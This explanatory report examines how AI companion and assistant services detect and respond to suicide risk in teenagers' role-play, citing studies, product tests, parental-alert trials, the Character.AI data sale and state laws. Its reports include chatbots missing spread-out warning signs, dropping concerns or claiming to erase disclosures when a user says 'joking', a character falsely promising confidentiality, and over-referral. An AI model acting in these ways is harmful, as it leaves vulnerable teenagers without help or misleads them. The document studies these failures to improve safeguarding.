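A character can follow every rule about romance, feelings and backstory while the teenager it is talking to is thinking about suicide. The service then has to recognise that the user may be in danger and guide them to human help, which is called crisis redirection. In a role-play, it usually also has to break character, which means that it stops speaking as Ines and speaks as an AI system to the real user.

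This takes six steps, and a service can get five of them right and still leave a teenager without help.

| Step | Options | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice a signal | Score each message, score the whole conversation, or keep a running list of signs | Five small signs arrive separately, and none is enough to raise an alarm. |
| Decide whether it belongs to the story or the user | Assume fiction, assume it is real, or ask | The service treats a real goodbye as a plot event. |
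| Judge the urgency | Suggest support soon, or urge help now | Every sad remark gets the emergency reply, or none does. |
| Respond | Stay in character, change the scene, break character, or refuse to go on | The chat ends with a telephone number and no explanation. |
| Connect the user to a person | Helpline, doctor or counsellor, trusted adult, help with writing to one of them | The reply names a helpline and then invites the user to keep chatting. |
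| Decide whether the story may resume | At once, later, with a different scene, or never | The user says "I was joking" and the same scene carries on. |

### Signals spread over many messages

Leah, the 16-year-old who plays a traveller in Ines's shop, mentioned giving her real guitar to her brother. An hour later, her traveller said she wouldn't need a return ticket. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) measures how much it matters when warning signs are spread out like this. Peart, Hafner and Rocher worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario had five signs, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well", that were worrying only in combination.

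Six models received the same 21 messages from a user who wanted help with everyday matters, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. In one version, all five signs appeared in the last message, and in the other, one appeared in every fifth message. Two of the support workers set the minimum for a good final reply, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety. They expected nearly the same reply in both versions, but most models did not give it.

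| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but its figure was only 3% because the workers usually wanted something firmer. The researchers also scored only the last reply, so a model that voiced concern at the 11th message and then returned to the topic of dinner got no credit for it. They tested the models without the extra instructions, memory and classifiers that a finished product may have. The models also weren't playing characters, and doing so could make their responses worse.

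A service can look at more of the conversation at once. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test built from Chinese group chats, models judged suicide risk less accurately without the surrounding messages, and the clearest signs appeared only after several turns. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system that agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on which message first showed it. That difference matters more in a live role-play than in a review of a finished transcript, because noticing the risk five messages late means five more replies from Ines.

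A running list for Leah might include the guitar, the ticket, the quarrel with her friends and her wish to avoid the school counsellor. The list has to show that the ticket is about the traveller and the other three items are about Leah.

### Why the question has to come from outside the story

To separate Leah's own statements from the traveller's lines, a classifier can look for clues, such as a detail that matches something she said about her own life. A better classifier would give a more accurate estimate, but only Leah can say whether she means what the traveller says, and she hasn't typed that.

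So the system should step out of character and ask Leah directly. If it asks as Ines whether the traveller is ever coming back, Leah will probably answer as the traveller, and the system will have no new information about Leah herself.

Studies have not found that asking about suicide puts the idea in someone's head, though many people worry that it could. In a trial published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 high-school students in New York State a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others, and this also held among students already at high risk. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies of adults and adolescents, and none found a significant rise in suicidal thoughts after asking.

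Health services also ask because people often don't volunteer what matters. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with British family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss. In the United States, the organisation that accredits hospitals requires mental health services to screen patients aged 12 and over for suicidal thoughts with a tested questionnaire. People may answer a machine more freely. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, people interviewed by an on-screen virtual human were less afraid to disclose things if they believed no person was controlling it.

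The answer can still be wrong. Of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. That figure reflects the staff's whole assessment, not just one question, but it is a good reason not to rely on a "no" alone. The screening research also took place where somebody could act on a "yes". No published trial appears to have tested the same question when an AI system asks it during a teenager's role-play.

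### Urgent and less urgent signs

An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology, also cited by Peart and colleagues, divided the warning signs of suicide into two groups by urgency. Threatening suicide, looking for a way to do it, and talking or writing about death call for immediate help. Hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood call for contacting a mental health professional.

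Stories often involve death, so in a role-play this division works better once the system has asked whether the user is talking about themselves and the user has confirmed it. The system can then ask whether the user might act on the thoughts tonight and whether anyone is with them.

Companion apps seem to handle the most urgent conversations badly. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated conversations with Character.AI, Replika and four general-purpose assistants. A language model played six people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, who were having suicidal thoughts or planning to act on them. Another model judged each reply.

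The three Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of conversations with users who were planning suicide. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since a reply had to match the seriousness of the risk to count as recognising it, and planning calls for a more serious reply. But GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in nearly all conversations of both kinds.

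Models that recognised a crisis also did not always reply safely. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour. The companion apps listened without judgment fairly often, but they referred users to crisis help only 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. Even the Character.AI therapist produced five or more harmful instances in 92.5% of its conversations, a slightly higher share than the character written as a best friend.

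The six users were simulated, and a single model did the judging. All six were written as residents of Singapore, and some mixed languages. Character.AI had also closed open-ended chat to minors by then, so a real teenager could have had these conversations there only on an account classified as an adult's. The gap in referrals is still too large for these limits to explain easily.

### Two replies to the same message

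Suppose Leah writes: "The traveller gets on the boat. She's tired of being a problem for everyone. I get that." The last three words might be about Leah herself. Here is one invented reply:

> This conversation can't continue because it may involve self-harm. If you are in crisis, call 988.

And here is another:

> I'm pausing the story here, and it's saved. I'm the AI system that writes Ines, and I'm asking about you, not the traveller. You said you get why she feels like a problem for everyone, and earlier you mentioned giving your guitar away. Are you having thoughts of suicide? You're not in trouble, whatever the answer is. If you might act on thoughts like that, I want you to call or text 988 now and go to someone you trust, because they can help you in person and I can't. If it would be easier to write to someone first, I can help with the message.

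The first reply is short and gives the number of the US crisis line, 988. But it assumes Leah is in crisis, ends the conversation as she was starting to say something, and leaves her to guess what she did wrong. If she was only writing a sad scene, she learns to avoid the words that prompted the reply.

The second says who is speaking, because Leah may be used to confiding in Ines and might otherwise reply as if Ines had asked. It explains why the story stopped, so the interruption is less likely to seem random. It asks one direct question and gives the helpline without waiting for an answer, in case she never replies. It doesn't say that the system is worried or loves her, because saying so would replace one imaginary relationship with another. Mentioning the guitar is the riskiest part, because it may make Leah feel watched, though it may instead show her that the question has a reason.

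Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that replies like the first can do harm of their own. They describe a user of the Chinese social network RedNote who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning cut the conversation off. From counselling research on broken trust between therapist and client, they infer that a sudden refusal may feel like rejection and discourage people from seeking help again. They propose a slower exit:

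1. Before any crisis, the system explains that it has safety rules and may have to apply them.
2. When a sign appears, it slows the conversation down and acknowledges the user's distress.
3. It explains the limit in ordinary language and makes clear that the user isn't to blame.
4. It offers two to four safe choices, such as a helpline or a message to someone the user trusts.
5. It checks whether the plan seems manageable.

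The first step would suit role-play well, because a teenager who has read at the start that the system may step out of the story is less likely to think that Ines has turned on her.

The ending is weaker. Ni and Yang suggest telling the user, "When you come back, we can keep building on what's working." That invites someone who already visits Ines every night to depend on the system a little more. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) instead recommends that a chatbot give crisis resources, urge the teenager to turn to an adult and avoid questions that prolong the chat. A reasonable compromise is for the system to stay in the conversation but offer only help with reaching a person until the teenager has done so.

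Neither side has trial evidence. Ni and Yang present their proposal as a hypothesis, and no published study appears to have compared an abrupt refusal with a gentler change of voice. It also seems that no one knows how often users follow a chatbot's referral. Common Sense Media states that it didn't test whether teenagers act on the advice or whether the helplines help them. Experts also disagree about what makes a good reply. In a study that Peart and colleagues review, three psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot replies and their ratings agreed poorly, because some prioritised safety and others prioritised keeping the person talking.

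The case for the second reply therefore rests on the research about asking, on common sense about how people react to being cut off, and on how little harm the reply does when the alarm is false.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service has one million conversations, and 2,000 of them involve a real crisis. Its detector finds 90% of the crises and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. These rates are invented, but the share of crises is plausible. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, though that is a share of users, not conversations.

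- Of the 2,000 crises, the detector finds 1,800 and misses 200.
- Of the 998,000 other conversations, it wrongly flags 19,960.
- It raises 21,760 alarms in all, of which 1,800, or about 8%, are real.

A detector that correctly clears 98% of safe users therefore produces 11 false alarms for every correct one, because safe users far outnumber users in crisis. As with age checks, a more sensitive detector would find more real cases but also flag many more people by mistake.

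False alarms also affect some users more than others. A user with 100 ordinary conversations a year would get two on average, but a teenager who writes tragedies, or who uses a sailor's story to think about his dead father, might get one every week.

So the response to an alarm has to be one that the service would be willing to give to 11 safe users in order to reach one in danger. A short pause and a question pass that test. Closing the account or calling an ambulance doesn't. But the answer to the question changes the odds. Suppose that 80% of users in crisis say yes or give an unclear answer when asked, and that 5% of the others do too. The alarms then divide like this:

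| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Share in crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All alarms | 1,800 | 19,960 | 8% |
| Answer is yes or unclear | 1,440 | 998 | 59% |
| Answer is no | 360 | 18,962 | 2% |

Of the users who said yes to this one question, 59% are in a real crisis, compared with 8% of everyone who was asked, so a much stronger response is justified. The users who said no are mostly safe, but they are still about nine times as likely to be in danger as the average user, so the service shouldn't forget about them.

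This is the argument for grading responses, so that the system does more as a crisis becomes more likely and the danger more immediate. For a role-play, the grades might be as follows.

| What the system knows | What it does | Cost if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vague sign inside the story | Carries on, adds the sign to its list and keeps a help button on the screen | Almost none |
| Several signs, or one that seems to be about the user | Breaks character and asks | A minute's interruption |
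| The user says yes or won't give a clear answer | Keeps the story paused, gives a helpline and helps the user contact a particular person | A lost evening's play and some annoyance |
| The user may act soon | Urges emergency help and going to someone nearby, and ends the story for now | Fright, and perhaps a needless emergency call |

The help button deserves more attention than it usually gets because it is the only item in the table that reaches the 200 people the detector missed. The last two rows raise the question of whether the service should contact a parent, which has risks of its own.

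### When the story may resume

Deng and colleagues set out a design principle that role-play companions must never put staying in character ahead of the user's safety. This is easy to follow for one message, but harder afterwards, when the user wants the character, Ines, back.

Chatbots often back down when a user explains away a warning sign. In the 2025 tests, Meta AI told a tester posing as a teenager that purging can be a sign of disordered eating, then dropped the idea when the tester blamed an upset stomach. In 2026, a tester on a teen ChatGPT account described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. Common Sense Media reports that it replied, "Okay, I've removed those disclosures from memory," though it still recommended talking to an adult. Sometimes chatbots back down without any pressure from the user.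 ChatGPT refused to play a scene in which a character threatens to harm herself, then began narrating it in the next sentence.

If Leah answers that she is fine and the line was only about the traveller, she is probably telling the truth and the story can go on. The service should still keep the signs on its list, and it could move the plot away from the farewell at the harbour. If she says yes, the story should stay closed that night, even if she keeps asking for it. A sympathetic scene with Ines might calm her, but it might also replace the telephone call.

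But the rule must not punish honesty. If Leah learns that "yes" means losing Ines for good, she has a strong reason to say no next time. The second invented reply therefore tells her, before she answers, that the story is saved. Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes teenagers more truthful, either.

### Four chatbots in November 2025

Common Sense Media's two assessments of mental health conversations give the fullest picture of how general assistants handle teenagers in trouble. For the first, its researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions. They used teen accounts except on Claude, which doesn't offer them. They compared single, explicit messages with longer conversations in which the signs appeared gradually.

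All four usually handled explicit statements about suicide or self-harm well, but they did much worse in the long conversations, where the testers repeatedly found what they called "missed breadcrumbs". ChatGPT, for example, gave crisis lines to a tester who stated plainly that they were self-harming, but offered shopping advice when another tester hinted at it in a longer chat. Gemini's teen version responded enthusiastically to a user who believed they were receiving messages about the future. Claude was better than the others at piecing scattered signs together and harder to distract, which fits Peart and colleagues' results with later models.

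The assessment reports examples and patterns but few rates, so it is better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often.

### ChatGPT for Teens in 2026

For the second assessment, published on 7 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing group, ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, with the first round from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different prompts about mental health called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. The testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

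| Replies to the 201 prompts that included | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| A question | Nearly all | 13% |

After the launch, ChatGPT therefore missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists wanted. It had already missed 23% before the launch, so the teen version isn't responsible for most of the misses. The three-point difference is about six prompts and could be due to chance. A reply counted as a miss could still be useful, because nearly every reply now advised involving an adult, and telling a 13-year-old to talk to her mother didn't count as a crisis resource.

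The change in how often replies named a hotline is larger and harder to explain away. The share fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. As before, 88% of replies on suicide and self-harm included some crisis resource.

The institute also requires chatbots to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of the five harms it considers most severe. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, beliefs that reflect impaired reality, and disordered eating. The other two are sexual exploitation and dangerous substances. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* argues that the bar should be high because a single miss can be fatal, so vigilance matters more than precision. That is sensible up to a point, but a chatbot could pass by sending everybody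 to a hotline. ChatGPT did something like this with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), giving a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts that didn't need one. Common Sense Media warns that teenagers may stop reading such referrals.

The most relevant result for role-play is that ChatGPT almost stopped asking questions to check for danger. Before the launch, it often asked whether the user felt faint or had taken anything. Afterwards it seldom did, even when a tester wrote about a friend who had said goodbye and stopped answering. A year earlier, Common Sense Media had criticised chatbots for ending their replies with questions that kept teenagers talking. If OpenAI was responding to that kind of criticism, it removed the wrong questions, because many replies still ended with an offer to continue the chat. Unlike "Are you safe right now?", an offer like "Want to tell me more?"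 does not help the system decide what to do.

ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or help with restricting food, and the clinicians considered much of its advice sound. Its replies also became about half as long, though their vocabulary rose from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. A request to compare two versions of ChatGPT's answer interrupted one conversation about psychosis.

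OpenAI rejects the findings. According to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, the company has three main objections to the safety results:

- Much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.
- Its age prediction can take up to two weeks, and users get some extra protection in the meantime.
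- Its own larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed hotlines to under-18s more often during the period of the study.

The first objection concerns the alerts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the timing made the findings "inaccurate". Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. Either way, linking has no obvious effect on whether a reply names a hotline. The second objection is fair for the test of adult accounts, which lasted seven days, but it doesn't affect the crisis results, because those came from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

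Only the third objection addresses the referrals, and both sides could be right. ChatGPT could have shown more hotlines overall but fewer where the psychiatrists wanted them, for instance if more teenagers were using it or if it gave hotlines to people who didn't need them. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish how often a hotline appeared in conversations that needed one, and Fried's report doesn't include that figure.

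The assessment has weaknesses that aren't among OpenAI's reported objections. The two rounds were weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model, rather than the teen settings, could have caused the differences. The institute didn't measure how closely its scorers agreed, and all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, although that would be a reason to expect a kinder verdict than "unacceptable risk".

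Neither assessment tested companion apps, which Common Sense Media had rated separately in *AI Companions Decoded* in April 2025. We therefore can't infer from ChatGPT's 74% how a Replika character would respond to a teenager. The crises simulated by Liao, Lim and colleagues suggest that referrals of any kind are much rarer on Replika.

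## Monitoring conversations and alerting adults

Over six weeks, the role-play between Sam and Ines became steadily more hopeless, though no single evening necessarily looked like a crisis. A service would have to compare conversations from different weeks to notice the change. It would then hold records about a grieving 15-year-old and have to decide who else should know.

### What a service can watch over weeks

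A service already records when Sam opens the app and how long he stays. With a classifier, it can also count certain kinds of statement. The table gives invented figures for three weeks of his use.

| | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per day | 40 minutes | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Nights active after midnight | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Mentions of seeing friends or family | 6 | 3 | 0 |
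| Statements that his grief won't ease | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Romantic remarks by Ines | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the rows could have an innocent explanation. Sam may stay up late because the school holidays have started, and he may see friends every day without mentioning them to Ines. Hours of use are an especially poor guide on a companion app. A court filing put average use of Character.AI at about two hours a day (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*), so a two-hour threshold would flag a large share of its users.

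It makes more sense to compare Sam with his own first week, and to act when his hours and statements change together. A direct remark can also be more informative than a count. One adult whom Deng and colleagues interviewed felt comforted during chats but afterwards preferred the character to people, and said "that realization feels bad".

A service can monitor repeated role drift without profiling anyone. Another interviewee said characters sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". If many users' chats with the same character drift that way, the service can correct the character without recording who the users were.

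Deng and colleagues also suggest tracking when risky exchanges begin, how long they continue and whether they recur. In their two-week study of adults, the first flagged exchange typically came 13% to 46% of the way through a day's chat. The timing varied more from day to day in the three more distressed groups, which the researchers interpret as a sign of unstable risk.

The irregular pattern may only mean that these groups role-played fewer fights, because the timing of a few flags varies by chance. Healthy users had about 5.6 flagged exchanges per person per day, and the anxious group had about 1.7.

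### Three proposed layers of protection

Deng and colleagues propose safeguards at three points: before release, at sign-up and during use. They did not build or test any of them.

The first layer is to test the model as users will meet it. Developers mostly test their models as a helpful assistant, but a companion app runs the same model as thousands of different characters. Under the proposal, developers would test many kinds of personality and disclose the failures, while each platform would test its own characters, instructions and memory settings. Ines's platform, for example, would test her with her full description and memories from earlier chats. This layer has the best support from other research, since several studies have found that playing a character can change how safely a model behaves. Developers and platforms could also reuse existing automated tests for much of the work.

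The second layer is screening at sign-up for vulnerability as well as age. Under Deng and colleagues' proposal, a new user might choose a reason for joining, such as writing stories or finding company, and the platform could then recommend more mentors and fewer high-risk characters. They don't want platforms to diagnose users or keep lasting psychological profiles. This screening could miss Sam if he chose "writing stories" to avoid discussing his father, or a user whose father died a month after sign-up. The proposal also treats romantic characters as high-risk, though the researchers' own data did not establish that they are.

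The third layer adapts during use. The service would use a classifier's results to track how the conversation is changing, giving more weight to self-harm than to sword fights. If the risk seemed to be rising, the service could offer support when the user leaves or soon afterwards. This suits slow changes like Sam's because it doesn't interrupt a scene. Waiting until then would be too late for someone in immediate danger.

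### Reminders, quieter characters and human reviewers

A break reminder is the mildest response. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, reminders in ChatGPT's teen version may encourage breaks and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool. However, Deng and colleagues cite researchers who argue that repeating "I am not human" may not help everyone and could create new risks. Many attached users already know that the character is artificial, so a reminder about the time may be more useful to them.

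On a companion app, the character can undo the reminder's effect. If Sam takes the advice and says goodbye, Ines may answer with a clinging reply like those De Freitas and colleagues found on five popular apps. A service that wants its reminders to work should also instruct its characters to let people leave. It could time the reminder for the end of a scene, when stopping is easier.

The service can also change how Ines behaves. It could temporarily instruct her not to mention the death of Sam's father unless Sam does, to ask about other people in his life, and to bring scenes to an end. Nobody else would need to read the chat, and a mistake would do little harm. But some users grieve when an update changes a character's personality, so the service should tell Sam what it has changed.

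Human reviewers can judge context that a classifier misses, but they are expensive. The hypothetical crisis detector in the previous section raised 21,760 alarms per million conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would need about 227 people working eight-hour shifts if each alarm took five minutes to review. Character.AI had 37 safety staff in September 2025. A smaller company could review only the most serious alarms, so its reviewers would never see the conversations of some teenagers in danger.

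### How parental alerts have performed

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and get safety alerts but can't read the chats, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* explains. In August 2026, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders.

According to *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026), the system looks for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to alert the parent. The parent receives a warning but not the conversation. The alerts work only if the accounts are linked, and Common Sense Media points out that parents must know about the controls, take the time to link the accounts and get their teenager's permission.

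In the October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT's teen version, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering any alerts. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The lack of alerts on new accounts is more worrying than the overall ratio in the title of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). That ratio may make the system look worse than it is, because a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message.

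The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. History is useful for noticing a slow decline like Sam's, but a child's plain statement that they want to die should trigger an alert even on the first day they use the account.

OpenAI objected that many of the accounts had not finished linking when the testing took place. A second test avoids most of that problem. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, published it in November 2026 as *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa describes how it worked:

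1. The researchers set up four pairs of accounts, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. Each teen account gave an age of 13.
2. They linked each pair and waited at least a day.
3. From 13 to 16 October, they asked each teen account the same 30 questions on the free version, starting a new chat every time. A third of the questions concerned suicide and self-harm, a third eating disorders and a third substance abuse.
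4. They returned to the answers they had judged safe and pressed further for up to 20 minutes each.

Two of the four parents received alerts. The British parent received one and the Irish parent received two. The second Irish alert warned that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teen account. Both parents got their first alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. No parent received an alert about eating disorders.

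These results count against OpenAI's explanation, since two parents received no alert even though their accounts had been linked for a day, and against the institute's, since two new accounts produced alerts almost at once. OpenAI may have changed the system between the tests, or the outcome may depend on the country, the wording or the reviewer. Four accounts are too few to tell, and outsiders can't see which conversations reached a reviewer.

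The center also judged whether ChatGPT's answers were harmful. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the harmful share rose to 82% after the further attempts. The questions were deliberately difficult and the testers persistent, so neither percentage measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the center doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products.

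Alerts for disordered eating sometimes work. In September, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute received one on a paid account registered to a 13-year-old. But for now, a parent can't treat the lack of an alert as evidence that a child is safe.

### When telling a parent can do harm

Suppose Leah, who plays the traveller in Ines's shop, has used the story to work out that she is attracted to girls. She hasn't told her parents, who would react badly. If the service sends them a transcript because her farewell scene suggests she may be suicidal, they will also learn about her sexuality. Even a short warning may lead them to search her phone.

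An alert could put a child with an abusive parent in more danger, because the parent might learn from it that the child has been talking about what happens at home. The service may not know about the abuse if the child has mentioned it only through a character or not at all.

The prospect of an alert can also discourage teenagers from confiding. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. If they expected a parent to find out, some might say less or switch to an unlinked account. The service would then have fewer signs of danger, and the parent would get no alerts. The survey can't show how many teenagers would react this way.

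When the danger is immediate, an adult nearby can do things that no chatbot can, such as sitting with a suicidal child or taking them to a doctor. Parents can't do this if they receive no warning, so a service needs ways to involve an adult without revealing everything or assuming that every parent is safe.

| Approach | What someone learns | Main advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
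| Full transcript to a parent | Everything the teenager wrote | The parent can judge the context. | It exposes secrets unrelated to the danger. |
| Warning without a transcript | That the teenager may be in danger | It reveals much less. | An unsafe parent still learns that something is wrong. |
| Regular summary | Hours and times of use | A parent can notice lost sleep early. | It can't detect suicidal thoughts. |
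| Chosen trusted adult | A warning sent to an aunt, for example | The teenager picks someone they would talk to. | The adult may be unavailable or choose to tell the parent. |
| Human reviewer | The flagged messages and some context | A trained person can stop a false or dangerous alert. | A stranger reads a private conversation. |

Summaries can also reveal private information. A weekly list of Leah's characters could reveal her secret as clearly as a transcript if one of them is a girlfriend, but a report of how often she was online after midnight would not.

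A trusted adult is probably the best addition to parental alerts, provided that the teenager chooses one before any crisis. The service could ask for two names in case one doesn't answer, and check that both adults have agreed. If Leah chose her aunt, an urgent alert might read:

> Leah named you as someone she trusts. She may be thinking about suicide. Please contact her now, ask her directly and stay with her if you can. You can call or text 988 for advice. We haven't included her messages.

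This gives the aunt enough information to act without revealing Leah's sexuality. But the aunt may live two hours away, so a reviewer might still have to contact a parent or the emergency services. Leah should know from the start when that could happen, and a character that promises to keep her secrets would mislead her.

### What happened to Character.AI's records

When two consumer groups tested Character.AI, a character posing as a therapist said that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. A model can produce such a promise of confidentiality because it fits the role of a therapist, regardless of what the company does with the chats.

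Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. The company then offered its app and users' conversations for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the records covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, and contained location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. A new owner could receive both the scores meant to identify people who need help and the chats used to produce them.

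Objections began within weeks. Smalley reports that the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for an independent privacy expert. Officials from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract contained none of them.

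On 14 November, the company chose a $10 million opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The deal required a court order allowing the chats to change hands without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

On 17 November, Judge Brendan Shannon ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on how any sale would affect users' privacy, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) describes. Three days later, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms. They argued that state law prohibits selling users' personal information, especially chats that people wrote as minors, and wanted the court to at least exclude children's conversations.

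The following week, in the court's most recent reported decision on the bidder, Shannon accepted the opening bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, which Character.ai announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, which Brinsa reports does not include access to user data. The court has not yet approved either sale and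 plans to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

The company denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running and needs the records so that users can keep their characters and chat histories. That is a real benefit to adults who would otherwise lose them. The company also says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

That exclusion would greatly improve the original terms, but it depends on knowing which accounts belonged to minors. The states told the court that minors used the service without adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, so many of their chats are probably stored under adult accounts. Someone who confided in a character at 16 may also be 19 now. The announcement refers to under-18 users, and it is unclear whether that covers chats that adults wrote as children, or what will happen to the records that don't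 transfer.

Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called bankruptcy "kind of a 'get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge' situation", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. That is too strong, because the court can restrict the sale, but users have had to rely on officials to defend promises they thought they already had.

A service can reduce this danger by keeping less data. It needs the weekly counts in the table to notice Sam's decline, but not six weeks of his messages, and it could delete each count after a few months. It could also store risk scores separately from chat histories and erase the scores when an account closes. Keeping less detail would make a reviewer's job harder and could remove evidence that a family later needs in court. Sam may also want to keep his story with Ines. He could save his own copy, and the service could still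 delete its risk scores.

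## What the law requires

Companies chose to adopt most of the safeguards described so far or did so under the threat of lawsuits, but American states have begun to require some of them. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force in December 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

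New York's law came first, in November 2025. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026, and several other states copied it. In September 2026 California passed a much more detailed law, SB 1119. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

| Safeguard | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 | Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 |
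| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that it is AI | Repeated every three hours in long chats | If users could be misled, and always for known minors | Repeated, in language suited to a child |
| Crisis protocol | Detection and referral | Prevention of harmful content, and referral | Also a parental alert or a direct helpline link if danger is imminent |
| Limits on content | No rule | A narrow rule on sexual content for known minors | Fourteen kinds of behaviour, including romance |
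| Breaks | No rule | A reminder every three hours for known minors | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Age checks | No rule | No rule | Check every user's age or protect everyone |
| Reports and audits | No rule | Yearly reports from July 2027 | Risk assessments, and audits from 2029 |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents |

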